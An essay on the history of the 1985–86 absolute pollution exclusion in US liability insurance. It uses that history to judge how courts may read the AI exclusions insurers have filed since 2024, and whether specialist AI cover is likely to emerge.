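# The 1985–86 absolute pollution exclusion as a precedent for insurers excluding AI risk

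## How US liability insurers came to exclude pollution in 1985–86

The absolute pollution exclusion is a clause in the standard American business liability policy that removes coverage for almost all pollution claims. Insurers wrote it in 1985 and began using it in 1986. Lawyers came to call it "absolute" because it dropped the earlier version's exception for "sudden and accidental" pollution.

Since 2024, US insurers have been filing exclusions for artificial intelligence, some of them also called "absolute", and people now argue over the pollution exclusion as a precedent. Some expect courts to narrow the new exclusions. Others expect specialist insurers to sell the missing cover separately, or think the worst AI losses are more than private insurers can cover and will need public money. Each view depends partly on how people interpret the 1980s, when insurers faced a harsh new law, heavy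 losses and repeated court defeats at about the same time.

### The policy and its drafters

A commercial general liability (CGL) policy pays when someone sues a business over an injury or damage to property. (Until the 1986 form, the C stood for "comprehensive".) Before the Second World War, insurers sold liability cover separately for each type of risk. From the 1940s, a CGL policy covered every kind of liability it didn't exclude, including risks its drafters had never considered. The insurer also pays for the defence. Miller explains in *Defense Department Pursuit of Insurers for Superfund Cost Recovery* (1992) that the duty to defend is broader than the duty to pay claims, because the insurer has to defend the whole suit if even one count might be covered.

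Most insurers base their policies on a shared form drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO). Two older rating bureaus merged in 1971 to form ISO, which now belongs to the data company Verisk. In a brief quoted by the District of Columbia Court of Appeals in *Antoinette Richardson v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Company* (2003), the District's insurance commissioner explained why insurers share a form. A single insurer seldom sees enough claims to price a risk, so insurers pool their records, which are easier to use when the policies have the same wording. ISO therefore both collects the claims data and drafts the form.

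Buyers have almost no say in the policy wording. A typical business can only accept or reject the form, and often sees it only after paying the premium. State regulators are the only outside party that reviews the wording before it is used. Once ISO has rewritten a clause and regulators have allowed it, coverage can change for businesses across the country as their policies renew.

### Three wordings and one leaking site

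A manufacturer might keep drums of used solvent on its own land. The drums rust, and the solvent seeps into the ground for ten years. Nobody at the company notices until the neighbours find solvent in their wells and sue.

Before 1966, liability policies covered pollution only if it counted as an "accident", a word the policy form left undefined. Many courts limited the word to sudden, identifiable events, though some included gradual pollution. In 1966 the drafters replaced "accident" with "occurrence", which they defined to include "injurious exposure to conditions" causing harm "neither expected nor intended from the standpoint of the insured". Insurers therefore had to pay for such harm even when the pollution was gradual, and they seem to have meant to cover it. Miller quotes an official of Liberty Mutual, a large insurer, who told an industry conference that the new form widened cover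 most in waste disposal, and that makers of paints and chemicals should be able to buy such protection.

They changed their minds within four years. In 1970 the Insurance Rating Board, one of ISO's predecessors, issued an endorsement (a page added to a standard policy to change its terms), and in 1973 the drafters moved its wording into the standard policy itself. The new clause excluded harm from releasing pollutants into land, air or water, but kept cover "if such discharge, dispersal, release or escape is sudden and accidental".

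Adler and Broiles (1986), in *The Pollution Exclusion*, connect this change with the environmental politics of the time. Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York was pressing for a law, passed in 1971, that made insurers exclude pollution from business policies unless it was sudden and accidental. He argued that a company might keep polluting if a small yearly premium protected it from the consequences. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. Adler and Broiles knew of no other state that copied the law, but the wording went into most CGL policies.

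Under the 1973 form, coverage for the drum site depends on what "sudden" means. If it means quick, ten years of seepage is excluded, but if it means only unexpected, the exception applies and the manufacturer is as well covered as in 1966.

The 1985–86 clause removed the exception. (PropertyCasualty360's *History of the CGL Policy* (2017) lists the form as a 1985 edition that insurers put into use in 1986.) The clause excluded injury or damage from the "actual, alleged or threatened discharge, dispersal, release or escape of pollutants", and it defined a pollutant as "any solid, liquid, gaseous or thermal irritant or contaminant". It dropped the old reference to land, air and water. A second part excluded the cost of obeying any government direction to test for pollutants or clean them up. The drum owner now loses cover for both the neighbours' suit and the clean-up order, however fast the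 solvent escaped.

The new exclusion protected insurers only under policies they had yet to sell. An occurrence policy covers harm that happened during its term, whenever the claim is made. If the neighbours sue in 1990, the manufacturer can still claim under its 1968 and 1975 policies for the damage done in those years. Miller, writing for military lawyers in 1992, did not analyse the new exclusion because virtually every case they would meet involved older policies. PropertyCasualty360 reports that New Mexico's Supreme Court was still deciding in 2012 what "sudden" meant in policies from 1977 to 1981, after a dam breach at a uranium mine released 94 million gallons of radioactive liquid.

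"Absolute" was also an overstatement. The main part of the 1986 clause applied in four settings:

- premises that the policyholder owned, rented or occupied;
- sites used for handling or disposing of waste;
- waste that the policyholder, or someone it answered for, was moving or treating;
- job sites where its contractors were at work, if they had brought the pollutants with them or had come to deal with pollution.

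A claim outside all four could still be covered. Plausible examples are a products claim from a customer injured by weedkiller on their own farm, and a completed-operations claim over a floor that gives off fumes after the contractor has finished and left. Wolverton's *Responsible for Pollution?* (1998) lists product liability among seven arguments that policyholders used to avoid the clause.

In 1990 a New York court considered such a case, in which Family Service of Rochester had delivered heating oil for months to a house whose tank was leaking onto the neighbours' land. The court found that the complaint fitted none of the exclusion's numbered paragraphs and refused the insurer's motion to dismiss. A later version of the exclusion also did not apply to some claims over smoke and heat from a fire that had got out of control. Courts later disagreed about much more than location, including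 whether carbon monoxide from a faulty furnace is pollution.

### Superfund and the word "sudden"

In 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, usually called Superfund, to clean up old hazardous waste sites. The act made liable a site's present owner, its owners at the time of the dumping, the companies whose waste was there and the hauliers who brought it. Liability was strict, so taking care was no defence. It was also retroactive, covering releases from before 1980 even where a company had used the best technology of its day. Courts added that liability could be joint and several, so any one party might owe the whole bill unless the defendants could show how to divide the harm.

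If the manufacturer had lawfully sent a tenth of the drums at a shared dump in 1965, it could now owe the cost of cleaning up all of them and have to recover the other contributors' shares itself. Its insurer had set the 1965 premium without anticipating such a law. According to the District of Columbia's commissioner, insurers became liable between 1970 and 1985 for "many billions of dollars" under laws that did not exist when they wrote the earlier exclusion. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals concluded that the 1986 clause was meant to protect insurers from such liabilities. It quoted a federal court's remark that the industry had reacted to Superfund "with lightning speed", although the standard form took about five years to change.

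Court rulings on the 1973 wording increased insurers' exposure. Judges generally read an ambiguous insurance clause against the insurer, because the insurer's side wrote it and the customer could not bargain over it. In *Lansco v. Department of Environmental Protection* (1975), vandals had opened the valves at a New Jersey oil depot and 14,000 gallons ran out, some of it into the Hackensack River. The court held that "sudden" meant unexpected and made the insurer pay for the clean-up. The result was hard to dispute, since the oil did escape abruptly. *Pollution Liability* (Glad and Forsyth, 1988), which argues the insurers' case (Forsyth was a lawyer at the insurer Travelers), accepts the result but objects to the court's definition, which had nothing to do with time.

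Another New Jersey court then applied similar reasoning to a slow leak. In *Jackson Township v. Hartford*, a town landfill had seeped into the aquifer that supplied residents' drinking water. The court called the exclusion ambiguous and treated it as a restatement of the 1966 definition, so the policy covered the damage unless the township had expected or intended it. Under that reading, the drum owner is covered, and the 1973 exclusion rules out almost nothing beyond what the 1966 form already did.

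Other courts had begun to disagree before the new form came in. Miller dates a run of decisions for insurers from 1984, most of them requiring a nearly instantaneous release. A justice of Florida's Supreme Court later changed position and explained: "I cannot wrench the words sudden and accidental to mean gradual and accidental." So when ISO dropped the exception, some courts had just started to enforce it as insurers wanted. But an insurer with customers in many states could not predict which reading a court would apply, and Adler and Broiles give this unpredictability as the reason for the rewrite.

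### The liability crisis of 1984–86

Pollution was only one of the problems in liability insurance in those years. Premiums for general liability rose from about $6.5 billion in 1984 to about $19.5 billion in 1987, and towns, social services and drug companies struggled to find cover they could afford. Policies also covered less. *Changes in Policies Set Limits on Risks to Insurers*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, identifies three main changes to the CGL form: the wider pollution exclusion, a cap on the total an insurer would pay under a policy, and the option of a "claims-made" policy, which covers only claims made while it is in force. Most buyers surveyed for GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1988) still held liability cover throughout 1985 and 1986, and the cancellations affected some of the less common types.

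Insurers blamed the courts. *The Liability Insurance Crisis* (Cohen and Whiteman, 1987), a briefing for Congress, records the industry's view that a "litigation explosion" was the main cause of the crisis. In *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987), the Yale law professor George Priest offered a theory of how the courts had caused it. Judges had spent decades expanding tort law, which governs compensation for injury, partly on the ground that businesses could insure. *Cleaning Up the Environmental Liability Insurance Mess* (Abraham, 1993) traces that reasoning to Justice Roger Traynor of California, who wrote in 1944 that "the risk of injury can be insured by the manufacturer". Priest argued that wider liability undermined the insurance it relied on, because it made the businesses in each insurance pool less alike. In his account, the safest businesses found the average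 premium a bad deal and left to insure themselves, which raised the average risk and the price for those that stayed, and then the next safest left.

The rival account starts with the insurers' own pricing. Property and liability insurance moves in cycles, and GAO put the last peak at 1978 and the bottom at 1985. GAO's *Insurance* (1987) attributes the underwriting losses partly to "cash-flow pricing", in which insurers sell policies cheaply to get premium money to invest. The losses reduced insurers' capital, and an insurer with less capital can write less business. An account in the Alaska Legislature's files, apparently from the industry, reports 20 insurer insolvencies in 1984 and 22 in 1985.

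Whether insurers were losing money depends on the period measured. Adler and Broiles report that property and casualty insurers lost $3.55 billion in 1984, their first net loss since the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. GAO (1986) found a net gain of between $52 billion and $79 billion over ten years. It also calculated that the general liability line would have broken even in 1984 with 30% more premium. Premiums then tripled in three years. Past losses alone make it hard to explain so large an increase, but the comparison is rough because insurers price for future claims, and Superfund gave them reason to expect bad ones. The industry's after-tax gain reached about $19 billion in 1986, roughly double the year before.

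Tort law had been expanding for decades, so it doesn't explain well why the shock arrived within two years. The insurance cycle explains the timing better, but it doesn't explain why the pollution exclusion stayed after profits returned in 1986, with much the same wording through later editions of the form. Superfund and the court rulings on "sudden" look like the stronger causes of the exclusion itself, as opposed to the price spike.

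### The antitrust suit

In March 1988 a group of state attorneys general, led by those of California, Maryland and New York, sued insurers, brokers, ISO and several reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers against their own large losses. According to the case record kept by NAAG, the attorneys general's national association, the states accused 32 defendants of conspiring to remove from the standard policy "long-tail" cover, meaning cover for claims that surface years after the event. They allegedly did so by manipulating ISO's drafting process and boycotting other insurers. One of the changes the states challenged was the end of cover for sudden and accidental pollution. A spokeswoman for the industry's information institute told Education Week (1988) that every state's insurance commissioner had approved the policies and that nothing was covert.

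Agreeing on common wording was not illegal in itself. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts "the business of insurance" from federal antitrust law so far as the states regulate it, except for boycotts. A trial judge dismissed the case because of that exemption, but an appeal court revived it. The US Supreme Court's *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. et al. v. California et al* (1993) then settled three legal points. American insurers did not lose the exemption by acting together with foreign reinsurers. The London reinsurers could be sued in an American court because British law did not require them to do anything that American law forbade. The Court also defined a boycott as refusing unrelated business to pressure someone into agreeing to terms. Under that definition, a reinsurer that refuses to cover pollution until the wording changes is bargaining over terms, but it is taking part in a boycott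 if it also refuses to reinsure the same company's unrelated policies until then.

On this test, most of the relevant claims could go forward. The Court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it took the states' allegations as given. No court ever decided whether anyone had conspired. In October 1994 the defendants agreed to pay $36 million without admitting guilt, saying they wanted to avoid the cost of more litigation, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Insurers End Antitrust Suit for $36 Million* (1994). They also accepted a five-year injunction and a new ISO board on which seven of eleven members would come from outside the insurance companies. J. Robert Hunter, then insurance commissioner of Texas, asked what was independent about a board that insurers had selected. Texas had brought its own suit, which the defendants settled for $6.6 million plus costs.

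The collusion theory therefore remains untested. It is also less necessary to explain the pollution exclusion than the rest of the crisis, because after Superfund each insurer had its own reasons to stop covering pollution, and insurers could lawfully draft a shared exclusion through ISO. Most of the settlement money went to a new institute and a database to help public bodies manage their risks, and the pollution exclusion stayed in the policy form.

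## The AI exclusions since 2024 and whether courts will apply them as written

The insurer W.R. Berkley was the first to call an AI exclusion "absolute". It introduced the clause in 2025 for three kinds of specialist policy: directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which pays when someone sues a company's managers; errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, for mistakes in professional work; and fiduciary insurance, for the people who run staff benefit plans. The pollution exclusion changed a different policy, the CGL policy.

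National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints Berkley's clause in full. The clause excludes any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI "by any person or entity". Its examples include a chatbot's promise to a customer and a company's failure to notice something an outsider had faked with AI. It also excludes any demand or order that the company "investigate, study, assess, monitor, address, contain, or respond to" the effects of AI. This wording looks borrowed from the pollution exclusion. Four of the verbs (assess, monitor, contain and respond to) also appear in the clean-up part of that exclusion, as the District of Columbia Court of Appeals quoted it in 2003.

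In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from corporate policies. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that claims over it would probably increase. Insurers also pointed to recent lawsuits, such as Wolf River Electric's suit against Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-written search summary. Such a filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and the insurer may never use it.

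The ISO forms are the closest parallel to 1986, because they attach to the CGL policy. ISO published them in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's own description of the three:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (libel, for example) arising out of generative AI.
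- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury cover.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage cover from a separate ISO form for products and completed work.

### Take-up in 2026

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 23 April 2026 report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. It adds that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April, some for the ISO forms and some for their own versions.

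The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the marketplace found 4,078 state-level filing records up to 31 July, in 49 states and the District of Columbia, compared with none in mid-2025. Of those, 2,369 were in force.

These are records, and nobody has published a corresponding count of policies. An insurer that files one form in forty states presumably produces forty records, and a record in force could correspond to thousands of policies or to none. Rosanes returned to the subject in September with *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026), but the title was based on the same figure of 2,369. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers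 were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer Jergler also interviewed, expected rapid adoption but thought the extent would stay unclear until renewals came in.

### The AI wording beside the 1986 clause

The law firm Jones Day, writing for policyholders in *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, briefly likens the AI exclusions to what insurers have "attempted to do with pollution and cyber risks". The word "attempted" suggests the firm doubts how well this worked. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI*, compares the AI exclusions only with cyber exclusions. The pollution comparison partly holds, but the AI clauses differ from the 1986 clause in ways that matter in court.

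The 1986 exclusion was part of the standard form, so a business got it by default. The ISO AI exclusions are optional endorsements that an insurer must choose to attach, which leaves buyers room to bargain. Jones Day advises them to ask for the exclusion's removal, or at least for an exception where AI use was incidental. McMullin thinks some insurers will hold back from using broad exclusions because they make a policy harder to sell. The add-on format also helps policyholders with older policies. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a post on the insurance-buyer blog Policyholder Pulse, argues that if an insurer needed an exclusion in 2026, its 2023 policy without one probably covered AI claims.

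ISO's definition of AI is broad, and Berkley's is much broader. ISO's covers a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. Berkley's covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions", which includes software that companies used for years before chatbots. The 1986 definition of a pollutant was about as broad as Berkley's definition of AI. But the pollution clause also required a "discharge, dispersal, release or escape", and its main part applied only in four kinds of place. The AI exclusions have no equivalent limits. Under CG 40 47, the injury only has to arise out of generative AI, wherever it happens and however small the AI's part.

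In February 1986 ISO wrote to insurers on its liability committee that the new pollution exclusion left cover in place for claims over products and completed operations. The AI exclusion CG 40 47, as Verisk describes it, makes no such exception, and CG 35 08 is specifically for removing AI from products cover. Berkley's clause applies to any product or service "incorporating Artificial Intelligence". A manufacturer whose weedkiller injured a customer could therefore still hope for cover after 1986, but one whose AI-designed machine guard fails in 2027 may have none.

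Another difference is that insurers adopted the pollution exclusion after heavy losses but have introduced the AI exclusions before any on that scale. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, describing "very limited claim activity to date" in October 2026. CSIS cites a count in which US lawsuits over generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. But the largest settlement CSIS mentions is Anthropic's, for $1.5 billion, and CSIS writes that the AI developer is paying it from its own balance sheet.

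### How courts divided over pollution

Lawyers still write about disputes over the AI exclusions mostly as something to come. Lyons, in December 2026, warns of a new generation of disputes, and Policyholder Pulse calls it uncertain how courts will apply the exclusions. The pollution cases are therefore useful evidence, although courts in those cases split on whether to apply the exclusion as written.

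In September 1990 a furnace in a two-storey commercial building in Lincolnshire, Illinois, began to give off carbon monoxide. Six people who worked there sued the owners, Harvey and Nina Koloms. The owners' insurer argued that the pollution exclusion applied because carbon monoxide is a gaseous contaminant and had escaped from the furnace. That argument is hard to answer on the wording alone, and the Illinois Supreme Court partly conceded this in *American States v. Koloms* (1997), agreeing that the language was "quite specific" on its face. But the court held that the exclusion applied only to "traditional environmental pollution", so the insurer had to defend the owners.

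The judges worried mainly that a literal reading would exclude accidents that nobody would call pollution. They cited a federal court's example of someone who slips on spilled drain cleaner, which is an irritant. They concluded that insurers had written the clause because of the cost of environmental lawsuits. They also treated "discharge", "release" and the other verbs as terms from environmental law, which suggested that the drafters had the outdoor environment in mind. One judge, James Heiple, dissented, calling the ruling "contract reconstruction" and writing that, if it stood for any principle, it was "that words have no meaning".

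The supreme courts of California and Florida disagreed about whether the pollution exclusion applied to insecticide. In California's *MacKinnon v. Truck Ins. Exch.* (2003), a landlord had hired a pest control company to spray for yellow jackets, and a tenant died. Her parents alleged that nobody had warned her about the spraying or moved her out. The court held that an exclusion must be "conspicuous, plain and clear", and that this one did not plainly exclude ordinary carelessness with a pesticide. In *Deni Associates v. State Farm* (1998), where someone accidentally sprayed insecticide on bystanders, Florida's Supreme Court had found the words clear, applied them, and refused to consider the drafting history.

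The California court thought most state supreme courts had adopted the narrower reading. Its footnote lists ten decisions for that reading and five for the literal one, but Pennsylvania appears on both lists. Within two years, Wisconsin's court found coverage for a carbon dioxide claim and denied it for a lead paint claim. A federal appeals court that counted more widely in 1999 found 22 decisions for the narrower reading and 17 against. Policyholders have the advantage overall, but courts in Florida and Texas apply the literal reading.

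### What insurers told regulators

Policyholders could also cite insurers' own statements. At a hearing of the Texas State Board of Insurance in 1985, a Liberty Mutual representative admitted that the new clause, read literally, could exclude claims where "no one would read it that way". The representative said customers would complain to the Board "quicker than a New York minute" if insurers refused a claim every time a bottle of Clorox fell off a grocery shelf. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals quoted this testimony in a case much like *Koloms*, as a sign that insurers had described the clause as narrower before approval than they later did in court.

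The dissenting judge in that case, Stephen Glickman, thought the Clorox remark was consistent with the insurers' later position, since no one would call slipping on bleach pollution. He also quoted ISO's February 1986 letter, in which ISO told insurers that the drafters had "consciously used broad terms" so that courts would uphold what they intended. The letter is better evidence of the drafters' intent than one witness's joke about bleach, although it went to insurers and not to regulators.

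Even a clear promise to a regulator may not bind an insurer. In 1993, New Jersey's Supreme Court applied the 1973 pollution exclusion only as narrowly as insurers had described it to regulators, but most courts have rejected that doctrine. Policyholders' lawyers will no doubt search the AI filings for similar assurances. AIG's statement to Illinois regulators won't help them much, because it describes the technology as broadly as the exclusion does.

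### The insurers' answer

Insurers can reply that many courts enforced the pollution clause as written, and that even the courts that narrowed it still apply it to real pollution. A recent case from Illinois, where *Koloms* was decided, supports them. Residents of Willowbrook alleged that a medical-equipment sterilisation plant had released ethylene oxide for more than 35 years and caused cancer. The plant's owners argued that the emissions were not pollution in the *Koloms* sense because they had a state permit.

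In January 2026, the Illinois Supreme Court kept the *Koloms* limit in *Griffith Foods International, Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company* but held that a permit has no relevance to it. The court reasoned that the owners would not have needed a permit if the gas, ethylene oxide, weren't pollution. The policies dated from 1983 to 1985 and carried the older wording, so the case did not test the 1986 clause. Simpson Thacher's *Third Circuit and Illinois Supreme Court Each Hold That a Pollution Exclusion* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court, applying Pennsylvania law, had enforced a pollution exclusion against another ethylene oxide claim a month earlier.

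The phrase "arising out of" also helps insurers, because courts often take it to require only some causal link. Policyholder Pulse, which argues for policyholders, concedes that the phrase "can be read expansively" but relies on the general rule that courts read exclusions narrowly and on rulings that refused to apply such phrases to remote connections.

Some of the reasoning in *Koloms* would be hard to reuse for AI. The judges could point to environmental verbs in the clause, but CG 40 47, as Verisk describes it, has no similar wording. They could also find a purpose narrower than the wording, because the lawsuits that had frightened insurers in 1985 were well known. AI litigation has barely begun. A court that wanted a narrower purpose might find one in Lam's remark that the technology would create "exposures that were never contemplated before". On that reading, the exclusion removes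 coverage for new kinds of risk but not for old kinds that happen to involve AI. An insurer would answer that Lam was talking to a trade journalist and that the form has no such limit.

The argument from absurd results applies much better to AI exclusions, and it gets stronger as businesses use more AI. Indiana's Supreme Court refused in 1996 to read the pollution clause literally because doing so "would negate virtually all coverage". Policyholder Pulse makes the same argument about AI. If staff use it in marketing, hiring, logistics and customer service, almost any claim will have some connection to it, and the business has paid for a policy that covers very little. In a survey that Rosanes cites, 38% of contractors reported a measurable effect from AI on their business in 2026, up from 17% a year earlier. The absurd-results argument looks like the policyholders' best, at least where AI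 played a minor part. It is weaker where the AI's own output caused the damage, because a policy that excludes those claims still covers many others.

### An injury and an AI-written safety report

A white paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, which sells software for workplace investigations, warns about claims in which AI output contributes to an injury. Suppose a warehouse company has a near miss at its loading dock. The safety manager gives the maintenance logs and witness notes to a generative AI tool, which drafts the incident report. The draft puts the near miss down to a careless driver and omits a worn hinge pin that the logs mention twice. The manager signs it, and nobody replaces the pin. Four months later the dock plate drops onto the foot of a delivery driver from another firm, who sues the warehouse for negligent maintenance. (The driver works elsewhere because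 a CGL policy usually leaves injuries to a company's own staff to workers' compensation.)

If the policy carries CG 40 47 and the court reads it literally, the insurer can simply argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, because a correct report would have led to a repair. On that reading, it doesn't matter that the manager should have checked the draft or that the maintenance crew had seen the pin, and the company has to pay the driver and its own lawyers.

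A court that followed *Koloms* would ask what kind of hazard the exclusion was meant to address. A badly maintained dock plate is an old hazard, and businesses buy CGL policies to cover such accidents. The dock accident also fits what federal judges in a pollution case called "everyday activities gone slightly, but not surprisingly, awry", so the insurer would pay the whole claim.

Even a court that reads the exclusion fairly literally might require the insurer to defend the company. Courts such as Illinois's decide whether an insurer must defend by comparing the complaint with the policy, and this driver may not know that AI had anything to do with the report. If the complaint mentions only a worn pin and a falling plate, the insurer has no obvious ground to refuse. The AI's role would emerge later, when the two sides exchange documents, and the insurer and the company would then argue over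 who pays the settlement. The company could then try to show that the accident would have happened anyway, perhaps because the crew had ignored the pin for a year before the report. Policyholder Pulse lists an independent cause like this among the grounds on which courts have found cover despite an exclusion.

If the policy carried CG 40 48 instead, the AI exclusion would not apply to the driver's claim, because that form does not exclude bodily injury. The insurer would have a stronger case if the driver had followed loading instructions that the tool wrote and the tool had got the weight limit wrong, because the AI's error would then be the direct cause of the injury. Even a court that favors the *Koloms* approach might then apply CG 40 47 as readily as the Illinois judges applied the pollution exclusion to ethylene oxide.

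Many claims will probably resemble the first version, with AI somewhere in a chain of ordinary mistakes. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, told analysts in October that where AI is an extension of an existing risk, "it will be impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" to the loss. Doyle said on the same call that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh arranges insurance for buyers, so it has an interest in keeping AI inside ordinary policies. But the dock case supports the complaint, because the company could not know when it bought the policy whether it had cover, and neither could its insurer.

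## Whether specialist insurance replaces the cover that exclusions remove

The warehouse company in the dock case might have bought separate AI insurance, and insurers say this is how the exclusions are meant to work. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re's view that CGL insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Excluding AI lets them keep selling the general policy without guessing at a price for AI risk, while specialists can study that risk and charge for it separately. Verisk's Joe Lam told Jergler that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". The customer would then lose the whole liability policy, not only the AI part.

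With pollution, specialists did eventually sell the missing cover. It took them well over a decade, and many businesses never bought it.

### Pollution cover after 1986

Some insurers had sold separate pollution policies since the 1970s, and federal rules created demand for them. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required hazardous-waste sites to show that they could pay people they harmed, either through insurance or from their own assets. A landfill needed at least $3 million per incident for gradual pollution, on top of $1 million for sudden pollution. Congress ordered landfills and similar sites to close if they couldn't meet the rules by November 1985.

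The specialists left the market at about the same time as the general insurers. *Environmental Insurance and Reinsurance*, a 2020 presentation to actuaries by Vuono, Heidemann and Greer, counts more than 40 insurers offering ISO's separate pollution form in 1984 and only one pollution insurer, AIG, in 1985. GAO's *Issues Surrounding Insurance Availability* (1987) found that AIG was still the only company actively selling the cover. AIG had cut its top limit from $20 million to $10 million and then raised it to $12.5 million. A few hundred of the more than 100,000 companies that handled hazardous substances held its policies. Cover for petroleum tanks was similarly scarce. According to GAO's *Superfund* (1988), one substantial insurer was left in July 1987 after at least six others had dropped out.

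For GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988), the auditors sent questionnaires to 1,667 sites and based their analysis on 644 that had disposed of hazardous waste on land. The sites reported this much cover for gradual pollution:

| | 1982 | 1984 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 7 | 19 | 12 |
| Policies | 14 | 76 | 17 |
| Total cover | $232 million | $1,394 million | $212 million |
| Median price per $1,000 of cover | $1.20 | $2.70 | $13.17 |

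By 1986 the amount of cover was back below its 1982 level, at eleven times the price. Eight of the twelve insurers in the last column had written only one policy each, which is consistent with the finding that only AIG was actively selling. Some of the remaining policies transferred no risk because their deductible equalled their limit. These policies met the EPA's requirements, but the landfill owner would have to bear the loss.

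Specialist insurers had the same reasons to leave the market as other insurers, Superfund and the court rulings, and they were also losing their reinsurance. Foreign reinsurers began to withdraw in 1984, and by 1987 GAO could identify only two that still accepted pollution risks, both selectively. So the exclusion did not pass the risk to specialists who were ready to price it. AIG comes closest to fitting the industry's account. Its officials said they had succeeded by assessing each site and its managers before offering a policy. But they also estimated that only 400 of the 2,000 applicants AIG had approved over the past year had bought a policy, perhaps because the price was too high or the cover too narrow.

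By 1991 more insurers were selling pollution cover. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1994) identified 24 that provided it in some form. Yet land-disposal companies found it about as hard to get in 1991 as in 1986, and the price had risen by about 29%. Of all the waste companies surveyed, 44% had been refused cover at least once in the past decade.

Specialist pollution insurance did not really recover until later in the 1990s. IRMI's *The US Environmental Liability Insurance Market* describes a market with about $1.2 billion in yearly premiums in 2000, in which most of the major insurers offered $100 million of cover per loss. It attributes the growth to profits on the early policies, better loss data, and demand from property deals, since banks had become wary of lending on land that might be contaminated. PropertyCasualty360's *Pollution Solution* (2011) counts four companies with dedicated pollution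 products in 1990, about ten in 2000 and at least 40 by the end of 2010. A business that lost its cover in 1986 therefore waited perhaps ten to fifteen years for a competitive market.

That market is still fairly small. *Environmental Insurance* (2024), from the state regulators' association, NAIC, estimates annual premiums at about $2 billion as of 2021. A sponsored feature in Insurance Business, *From benefit to requirement*, gives more than $3 billion for 2025. If the IRMI and NAIC figures are comparable, premiums grew by about 2.5% a year between 2000 and 2021, not much faster than inflation. IRMI had expected 20% to 25%. Buyers with ordinary risks are now well served. *Snapshot* (Heft, 2026) describes new sellers and aggressive competition in cover for polluted sites, although only a few insurers offer as much as $50 million of cover, less than the big sellers offered in 2000.

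The replacement also differs from what the CGL policy used to provide. IRMI says the standard site policy covers named locations, pays only for claims made during its term, and counts legal costs against the limit, though it can be extended to clean-up on the buyer's own land. Many businesses don't have specialist cover, and NAIC warns that a great number wrongly believe their general policies cover pollution. Vuono and colleagues' list of buyers starts with companies that must buy because of regulation, followed by those whose lenders or contracts require it. Specialist insurance seems to have replaced the lost cover mainly for businesses that had to buy it.

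### The 1986 risk retention law

Congress also let businesses insure each other through risk retention groups, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. A 1981 law had allowed these groups for product liability, overriding state laws that prohibited them. The Risk Retention Amendments of 1986 extended this to other liabilities that the members have in common, and that year's Superfund amendments confirmed that pollution was included. A few dozen chemical distributors, for example, could each put in capital, pay premiums to their group, and draw on it when one of them was sued.

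The first pollution groups struggled. GAO found three being set up in 1987, two of which had missed their start dates. The third was for very large companies, and its founder gave up in August because they would not put up the capital. An earlier pool for waste companies had failed because its organisers could not find a way of sharing the costs that both the few giants and the many small firms thought fair. ACE and XL, two buyer-owned pools with about 300 participants each, did cover sudden releases, but only above a high threshold of losses, and they excluded slow leaks. (By 2000 an XL company was among the four insurers with the highest limits for pollution, so a buyers' pool can grow into a real competitor.)

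In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) think groups like these could form for AI in sectors where members have similar exposures. The waste companies' experience supports that condition, but it also suggests that such groups help small firms least, because members have to supply capital before anyone is covered.

### Cyber insurance as a rival precedent

Many insurers would rather compare AI with cyber risk. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, says that they excluded cyber losses, created a new product for them, and are now applying the "same playbook" to AI. Insurers call hacking and malware losses "silent cyber" when they fall on policies written without considering them. The problem became urgent after NotPetya, a malware attack that spread to companies around the world in 2017. The Lloyd's insurance market in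 London then told its insurers to state in their policies whether they covered or excluded cyber losses.

Even cyber insurance, the precedent that insurers prefer, developed slowly. Separate cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s with narrow cover and low limits. During the 2000s and 2010s, ISO added exclusions for electronic data and cyber losses to the CGL policy while the separate market grew. According to CSIS, large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers the claims records they needed, and cyber insurance became a mainstream product about 20 years after it began.

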